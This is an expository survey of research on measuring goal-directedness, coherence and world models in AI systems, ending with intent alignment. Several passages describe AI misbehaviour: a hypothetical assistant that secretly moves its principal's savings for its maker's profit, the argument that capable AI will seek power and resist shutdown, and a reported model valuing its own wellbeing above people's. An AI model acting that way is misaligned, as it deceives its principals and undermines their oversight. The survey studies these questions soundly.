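The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it chooses right, and 30% if it chooses left. If experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the floor sends it the wrong way 75% of the time.

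The diagram so far assumes that the mouse wants cheese, which further experiments can test. The experimenters could hand out cheese at random, so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets any. If the mouse still adjusts its choice when they change how slippery the floor is, it must value its position in itself. If it stops adjusting, it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. They could also check that the mouse ignores changes to the cheese once its choice has no effect on anything, which would confirm that it was choosing for the sake of the consequences.

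Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind recover the correct diagram, even when the system contains several agents with different utilities. The proof makes the strong assumptions that every agent chooses optimally after every change, can find out about the change, and never switches between equally good policies without a reason. For example, a mouse that still wants the cheese may fail to adapt because it hasn't noticed that the cheese moved.

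The definition also has some unexpected consequences. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in cold weather even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy is fixed and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

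A language model's weights are also usually fixed after training, but a developer can tell the model that the effects of its actions have changed. If the model then acts differently, it passes the test without retraining.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test has only two possible answers: a system either adapts or it doesn't. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a measure of degree. Like Dennett, they ask how useful a goal is for predicting what the system does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, it is

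MEG = max{π′} E{π} [ Σ{*D*} ( log π′(*D* | *x*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

The curly brackets again show what each operation ranges over. *D* is a decision, *x* is what the system knows when making it, and *n* is the number of options. The first logarithm is higher when the prediction π′ gave more probability to what the system did. The second is the score for guessing at random. The formula averages the difference over the system's actual behaviour, and the final score is the average for the best available prediction.

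The predictions π′ must come from the hypothesis that the system is pursuing U with some level of competence. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so the predictions assume nothing beyond the goal and the competence. When there is a single decision, these policies all have the same form. The probability of each option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times the option's expected utility. Every option is equally likely when β is 0, and the best option becomes almost certain as β grows.

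Their simplest example is another mouse, which sees cheese on its left or right and goes either towards it or away from it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is then a policy that also does so 80% of the time, which requires β = log 2, because

*e*^(log 2) / (*e*^(log 2) + *e*^(−log 2)) = 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

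The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guesser would score log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | β | Average log probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
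| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

The last row shows that a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores as highly as one that seeks it 80% of the time, because in both cases the cheese helps predict what the mouse does. Anyone who prefers to count avoidance as negative goal-directedness can add a minus sign to the score when the system does worse than random.

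Multiplying all the utilities by the same number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change MEG. But the highest possible score grows with the size of the problem. A mouse that makes ten such choices perfectly can score up to 6.9, so scores are comparable only between systems that face the same decisions.

When the observer doesn't know the utility function, she can choose some variables the system might care about and search for the function of those variables that gives the highest score. If the variables include the system's own actions, the trivial case can return, because for any deterministic policy, some utility function predicts it perfectly and gives it the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer leave out the actions and include only their results. They warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would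 tell us little.

The choice of variables matters less when they lie along a chain of causes. If a system's actions today can affect next week only through tomorrow, then its goal-directedness score for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about both score 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system can score above 0 for something it can't affect, and they count this as a strength. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MEG is meant to measure evidence, and a mouse's behaviour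 is evidence of whether it likes cheese only if there is cheese in the grid.

Their second objection is harder to answer, and one of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates it. In a grid called CliffWorld, a system crosses from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the drop. The researchers made the rewarded area one, two, three or four squares long and calculated the best policy for each length. As the area grew, the policy's score for the true reward fell, because a larger area is easier to reach by accident. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so it looked like the policy of a system whose goal was to reach only those squares.

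The true goal was "reach any of these squares", but the behaviour fitted "reach the nearest ones" better. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every goal has this problem. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Adding a condition to a goal makes a new goal, and the behaviour so far may fit both. An experimenter can often separate two particular goals, for example by swapping the cheddar for mozzarella, but she can never rule out every alternative.

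### Separating effort from ability

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time might not want it very much, or it might want it a lot but have a poor sense of smell. MEG can't distinguish these cases because it measures the mouse's success without accounting for its abilities.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure the first separately from the second. They define goal-directedness (GD) as the share of its achievable performance that a system actually achieves:

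GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Towers of random blocks average 15 cm, a model with its skills could average 18 cm, and it actually averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 67%. A model with poor skills can still score 100% if it does as well as those skills allow.

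To find out how well a model could do with its skills, the researchers gave it each part of a task separately. In one part, it had to estimate the height of a single block. Blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The model could measure as often as it liked. The researchers recorded the errors in its estimates, added similar errors to the block heights in the full task, and calculated which tower a model with those estimates would build. They repeated this calculation 10,000 times to get the average result the model could achieve.

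The tests covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task at each number of blocks (three, four or five).

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | No model clearly used its full ability |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Several models used their full ability |
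| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high, though no model did the task perfectly |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | No model clearly used its full ability |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best overall. On the two tasks that involved measuring, they fell short of their full ability by so little that the difference might be due to chance.

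Most of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. For blocks 8 cm and 9 cm tall, a single measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, while averaging ten measurements of each would do so less than 1% of the time.

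Models often do worse when they have more text to keep track of, which could also explain the shortfall. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models usually did better than when they managed the task themselves, so the length of the text was not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed far below what it could have achieved.

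The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a separate test of persistence, in which a tower of blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. However, all the evidence comes from stacking blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks from many fields.

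A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Companies often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with the goal of finishing promptly has a reason not to measure a block ten times. The score is also reliable only if the model uses its full ability on the separate parts. Otherwise, the researchers would underestimate its skills and overestimate its goal-directedness.

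Newer models have superseded all eight, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method still applies to any model whose task divides into separately testable parts. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because these models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both a model's behaviour and its internal representations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The map showed the whole maze, so the model never had to explore or remember.

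It did worse on harder mazes. About 97% of its moves were optimal on 7 × 7 grids, and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. Every move was optimal when there were no obstacles, compared with 67% in mazes with a single route.

A model could do well on some mazes through a habit, such as usually going right. To check for this, the researchers rotated each maze by 90 degrees, reflected it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. Its moves therefore seem to depend on where the goal is rather than on the maze's orientation.

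The researchers then tested mazes in which a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. In other mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt don't fully override this association.

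To see what the model represented internally, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. One kind of probe predicted what was in each square of the maze. Before the model started reasoning, a non-linear probe was right about 70% of the time. Its best result was 76%, on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39%. The non-linear probe placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was much worse at finding walls. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

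Another kind of probe was used to predict the model's next moves. It predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guesses. For five moves or more, it was more accurate before the reasoning than after. It got the first five moves all correct 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% expected from random guesses. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, however, because paths through a maze often continue in a straight line. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a rough picture of the whole maze towards the next move.

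They then used the decoded maps to check whether the model's mistakes in the real maze were sensible moves in the maze as the model represented it. About 58% of the suboptimal moves were optimal on the decoded map, so poor information might explain many of the failures better than weak goal-directedness.

This part of the evidence is less convincing than the tests of behaviour. If the decoded maps showed what the model believed, its moves should fit them better than they fit the real maze. They fitted slightly worse, with about 83% of moves optimal on the decoded map and 87% on the real one. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced each blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. More moves counted as optimal when they allowed several candidate positions, but this would happen even if the maps were wrong, because more candidates make more moves acceptable.

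It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced some of its activations with activations from a maze with a different start or goal location. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions they had probed didn't affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once.

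### Whether the goal is in the system or in the description

Rajcic and Søgaard think none of these measures can be objective. In their view, a score shows how well a system fits the model someone used to describe it, not a property of the system itself. Besides the absent cheese and the endless list of possible goals, they point to what happens when a second mouse arrives.

Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The first mouse's best move depends on which is true, and the second mouse's bluff depends on what it expects the first to conclude. A diagram with one decision-maker doesn't show how each mouse's choice depends on the other. Methods for several decision-makers exist, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and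 these methods usually assume that everyone plays an equilibrium strategy, as Kenton and colleagues do. Theories of agents that predict one another avoid this assumption only by assuming unlimited computing power.

Looking inside the system may not solve the problem either, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted points into two groups, and a different classifier might have succeeded. It also has little bearing on Arghal and colleagues' probes, which read the activations of a single network as it ran.

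Their other reasons for doubt are more persuasive. A mouse may seek cheese while representing only "something yellow", so what it seeks depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. They also cite a 2024 study in which neurons in real mice tracked progress through a task. On their reading, the mice didn't need to represent the goal itself to reach it. If so, a probe for a representation of the goal could find nothing in an animal that reliably reaches the goal.

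The two sides agree on much of this. Orseau and colleagues already define agency relative to an observer, and MacDermott and colleagues describe their scores as evidence that depends on the chosen variables. Dennett never required a goal to be a separate object inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. For safety testing, they would prefer to watch many agents interact in realistic simulations, although a simulation may be out of date once people use the agents in new ways.

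Once an observer has chosen which variables to look at and which changes to make, whether the system adapts is a question of fact. Two observers who disagree about whether to call a thermostat an agent can still agree that it won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room.

Even an observer who has settled all these questions can learn only so much about a system's goals from its behaviour. A mouse that goes left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or dislike cheese and believe it is on the right. According to Arghal and colleagues, Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that there are strict limits on what anyone can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour when its picture of the world differs from reality or the environment changes after the observations end. This is a serious problem for testing AI systems before deployment, because two goals that lead to the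 same behaviour in every test may lead to different behaviour afterwards.

Experiments can partly overcome this limit. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can design a system's environments can in principle identify its goal. Their result requires the system to see everything, always act optimally and adapt perfectly to each new environment, and Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. Their own maze experiment still narrowed down a model's goal. When the maze had a door, GPT-OSS-20B collected the key every time, so the key could have been either a goal in itself or only a means of getting through the door. When the door was removed, the model still went for the key in 17% of runs. This showed that the key was usually only a means, but not whether those 17% of runs were mistakes or reflected a weak preference for keys.

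## Whether capable systems must have goals and world models

Because behaviour reveals a particular system's goals so imperfectly, some researchers have asked whether any sufficiently capable system must act as if it had a goal, and whether it must have an accurate model of its world.

### The coherence argument

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences amount to maximising expected utility. The preferences are between lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities. They have to satisfy four axioms:

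- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who prefers $10 to $5, and $5 to death, must therefore accept some tiny risk of death for a chance of $10 instead of $5.

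Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate utilities or know that it has any.

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. The usual reason is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent would rather have a ticket to Rome than to Paris, to Paris than to Oslo, and to Oslo than to Rome, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with the Rome ticket and $100. It pays $1 to swap Rome for Oslo, $1 to swap Oslo for Paris, and $1 to swap Paris for Rome. It now has the Rome ticket again and $97, and after 33 such rounds it has only $1 left.

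An agent that sees the three offers coming can escape this pump. Once it holds the Oslo ticket, it can work out that accepting Paris will lead it back to Rome, which it likes less than Oslo, so it turns Paris down. Philosophers have therefore looked for pumps that work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms.

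Writers on AI safety have used such results to predict what advanced AI will be like, apparently beginning with a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. The argument has two premises:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not choose dominated strategies.

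We will therefore be able to describe capable systems as maximising expected utility. Writers usually add that such a system will seek power and resources, which help with most goals, and will resist being shut down or having its goals changed.

### What counts as an outcome

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the theorem rules out behaviour only if someone restricts what counts as an outcome. Like the stone in the field, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what the robot does. Even the traveller's preferences are no longer cyclic if we count "Rome, after a swap from Paris" as a different outcome from "Rome, from the start". We call the traveller exploited because we assume it cares only about its ticket and its money.

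One can reply that realistic agents will want things that require money or other resources, and will avoid wasting them. If the only outcomes are the possible balances of a bank account, the axioms rule out many behaviors, including that of a trading program that keeps buying back what it has just sold. But we can restrict the outcomes to bank balances only because we know the program's developers trained it to make money. The argument then starts from a goal, so it can't show that capable systems must have one.

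### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the first premise. He found that none of the theorems people cite for it proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Arguments about bookmakers who can take money from an incoherent bettor constrain the bettor's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

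Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom an advanced agent could most easily do without. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what he calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

A money pump for such a person starts with her holding the egg and a dollar. Someone offers her the album in exchange for both, and since she doesn't prefer what she has, she may accept. He then offers her the egg back, without the dollar, for the album. She may accept this too, which would leave her a dollar worse off than when she started.

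But her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. She has given up the egg and the dollar, so she will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, and can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work on this agent either.

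Some critics reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. An example is an agent that works like a committee of two, rejecting any trade that either member dislikes. It would reject a trade that gives the first member 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and it would also reject the reverse trade. But if the two trades are equally likely to come up, agreeing in advance to accept either gives each member an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 unit. A committee that makes this agreement behaves as if it were maximising the sum of its members' utilities.

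Thornley answers that an agent with gaps could follow rules other than the veto. If it may accept any trade it doesn't positively dislike, it could accept both trades and still have its gaps. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, an online essay, states the first premise more precisely, proves that it is false in general, and then looks for versions that might be true.

The dispute affects what an observer would see less than one might expect. A woman who takes the album and then refuses the egg looks just like someone who prefers the album. An observer would see the gap in her preferences only if she started again on another day and kept the egg.

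### Selection theorems

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what structure a system will have if evolution, a market or a training process selects it for performing well in some class of environments, rather than what preferences a rational agent should have. He called results of this kind selection theorems. They assume only that the system performs well, which an experimenter can measure.

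The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows that under strong assumptions the best controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state, in which case the controller need not represent anything. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of this.

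*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved a stronger result about agents that cope with change. Like Kenton and colleagues, Richens and Everitt treat an agent as something that would act differently if the consequences of its actions changed. They ask what it must know to adapt well without retraining. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

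Their proof treats the agent as an oracle that gives its decision for any change in the environment. Suppose an inspector predicts whether a part from a batch is cracked, scoring 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The factory has a new way of cooling the parts, which cracks an unknown share *q* of them. Experimenters replace a random share *m* of the batch with cracked parts and tell the inspector what they have done. The probability that a part is cracked is now

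*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*

and a perfect inspector switches from "sound" to "cracked" when this passes one-half. If the switch comes at *m* = 37.5%, then *q* must be 20%. If it comes at about 17% for parts cooled the old way, the old method cracks 40%. The experimenters have learned the effect of the new method from the inspector's decisions alone, without examining a part.

Richens and Everitt show that mixing changes in this way can recover the whole network of causes behind the agent's utility, including causes the agent never observes directly. If the agent is slightly worse than perfect, the switches come at slightly wrong points. The error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall, and the weakest causal links may not show up. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can work out good decisions for every such change.

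The theorem assumes that the agent can cope with changes to any variable in its environment, and with random mixtures of changes, although it may be told what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's best decision depends on the environment. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses, though the authors expect that they could remove this restriction. The result holds for almost all environments, except a few finely balanced ones in which a variable has no effect on average utility.

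### Extracting a world model from an agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that have to achieve many different goals in their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, in a way that stays the same over time. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

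The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

Their proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch with some unknown probability. An experimenter tells it to pull the lever 100 times and gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways: the hatch opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot must commit to one at the start. If the true probability is 30%, then for *r* = 25 the second way succeeds about 84% of the time, so a good robot picks it. For *r* = 35, the first succeeds about 88% of the time. By raising *r* and noting where the robot switches, the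 experimenter can estimate the probability. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

The error in an estimate of a probability *P* is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event with a probability of 50%, this gives the following limits, in percentage points:

| Depth of goals | Agent succeeds 90% as often as the best possible | Agent succeeds 50% as often |
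|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 | 32 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10,001 | 0.75 | 1 |

Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals involve enough steps. But it may know little about rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, an agent with a 50% success ratio on goals 101 steps deep could misestimate that probability by 0.6 percentage points, six times its true value.

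An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need such a model. It has to know which lever is most likely to open the hatch, but not how likely that lever is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from even a perfect agent of this kind.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The world models recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of their environment, and to less general agents.

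The two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. An agent that knows what tends to follow each action can achieve every goal in a fixed environment, even if it doesn't know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. It may need that causal knowledge if someone alters the environment, so adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals.

Richens and colleagues caution that their proof shows only that the information is somewhere in the agent's policy. The agent may not use it to plan, and it may not know anything in the sense that a person does. The theorem also leaves open whether the agent has goals of its own. A planner derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and an observer who knows the agent's world infers the goal from the policy and the model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from the policy and the goal, so they have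 to supply the goal themselves. Their agent might be a tool that pursues whatever goal it receives.

### How consistent language models are

Whether current systems have consistent preferences is a separate, empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and made it choose one.

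They then fitted a model from psychology in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[ (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*) ]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* 84% of the time. The better these probabilities fit a model's answers, the closer the model is to having a single utility function.

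The fit improved as models became larger. Among sets of three outcomes, the chance of a cyclic preference fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if each answer were a coin toss. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

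The most widely reported results were about what the models valued. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves that related utility to the number of lives saved in each country, then compared the curves. They concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

One critic argued that when a model is asked whether it would prefer that 600 people in one group or 500 in another are saved from a terminal illness, it might consider which piece of news is more welcome, without assuming that the other group dies. The critic reran part of the experiment with options stating that the other group dies, and GPT-4o and a smaller version of it showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. Others doubted that answers to a questionnaire predict what a model would do when lives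 depend on its output.

The paper's lead author replied that the values were stable across the wordings his team had tried and during long programming tasks. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. The ranking of outcomes therefore looks more reliable than the exchange rates, which are the basis for any claim about how many lives a model would trade.

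Later tests have found less consistency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. It found widespread violations, though substantially fewer in models that reasoned for longer, according to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines whether the remaining inconsistencies are just noise. If a model with a single ranking and equally noisy judgements chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. On every set of questions, all the models tested broke this rule more often than a single ranking with this kind of noise could explain. Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to be noisier than others, which could account for some of the violations, but they still assume a single ranking.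 The paper found that several rankings predicted the models' answers better than one.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral choices that varied in severity and in the order of the options. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the model's choices fitted one ranking of moral principles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, did so in 10 of its 12 sets, but no model did so in all 12. Only eight of the 60 combinations showed a ranking that the model applied at least 90% of the time, and six of those eight were GPT-5.2's.

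Models can also be inconsistent in their beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone can sell it a ticket on each outcome for $1.10 in total, with each ticket paying $1 if its outcome happens. Only one ticket will pay out, so the seller keeps 10 cents either way. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee in this way from models' forecasts about shares. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the question could increase it tenfold.

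Andrews proposes using such profits as a penalty in training, since anyone can calculate them without knowing the right answers. Models trained this way might become coherent because of the penalty, whether or not capability alone would make them so. He warns that the penalty would not affect which goal a model's choices fit, so a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible aims.

The results on world models don't depend on whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can achieve the goals it is given. A language model that could achieve a wide enough range of long-horizon goals in an environment like the one they study would have to encode an accurate model of that environment, even if its preferences changed with the wording of a question.

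## Intention and intent alignment

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. His standard example of misalignment was a system that wants as many paperclips as possible while humanity wants to flourish. When GPT-OSS-20B collected a key it didn't need, an observer couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake or wanted the key. That difference matters a great deal under Christiano's definition, because the definition depends on what the AI is trying to do.

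### Trying and succeeding

Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its principal likes them, but he prefers oranges. Christiano calls this assistant aligned because it is trying to get its principal what he wants. An aligned assistant can also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI by accident. It may also misjudge when to ask about preferences, which depends on how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be.

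Now suppose an assistant that manages someone's savings moves them into a fund that profits the assistant's maker. It knows exactly what its principal wants, foresees that he would object, and hides the transfer. This assistant is misaligned even though it makes no mistakes. It would become more dangerous if it learned more about its principal, whereas the first assistant would become more useful.

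Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for systems that actually pursue good goals or deliver what people want. Christiano thinks broader definitions are defensible but add problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques.

He also describes his definition as extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. "Trying" can't simply mean pursuing whatever the training process selected for, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but people don't generally aim to have as many descendants as possible.

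### What an agent intends

One way to find out what an agent is trying to do is to ask what it would have done if a particular outcome had been certain anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this question into a definition. An agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

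for some alternative action *a*′. If the agent could get *O* without doing *a*, it would have no further reason to do *a*.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the money at 100, the trouble and risk of starting the fire at −20, and the loss of the car, which he mildly regrets, at −5.

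| | Bob starts the fire | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 75 | 0 |
| He gets the money anyway | 75 | 100 |
| The car burns anyway | 75 | −5 |

Bob wouldn't set fire to the garage if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still set the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen. Lawyers sometimes count a nearly certain side effect as "indirectly" intended, but this definition doesn't. A system can therefore do serious harm that it foresees but doesn't intend.

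An agent can also have several reasons that only together explain what it does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail is worth −200. If he has a 5% chance of going to jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 10 = 90. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. The same is true of Sibella, so the simple test implies that he intends neither death. But if both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, and he would not plant the bomb. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were going to happen anyway, and every outcome in that set counts as intended.

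What an agent intends by an action depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. But if everyone expected him to take another job with the same pay, the comparison is with that job, and he intends only to impress her.

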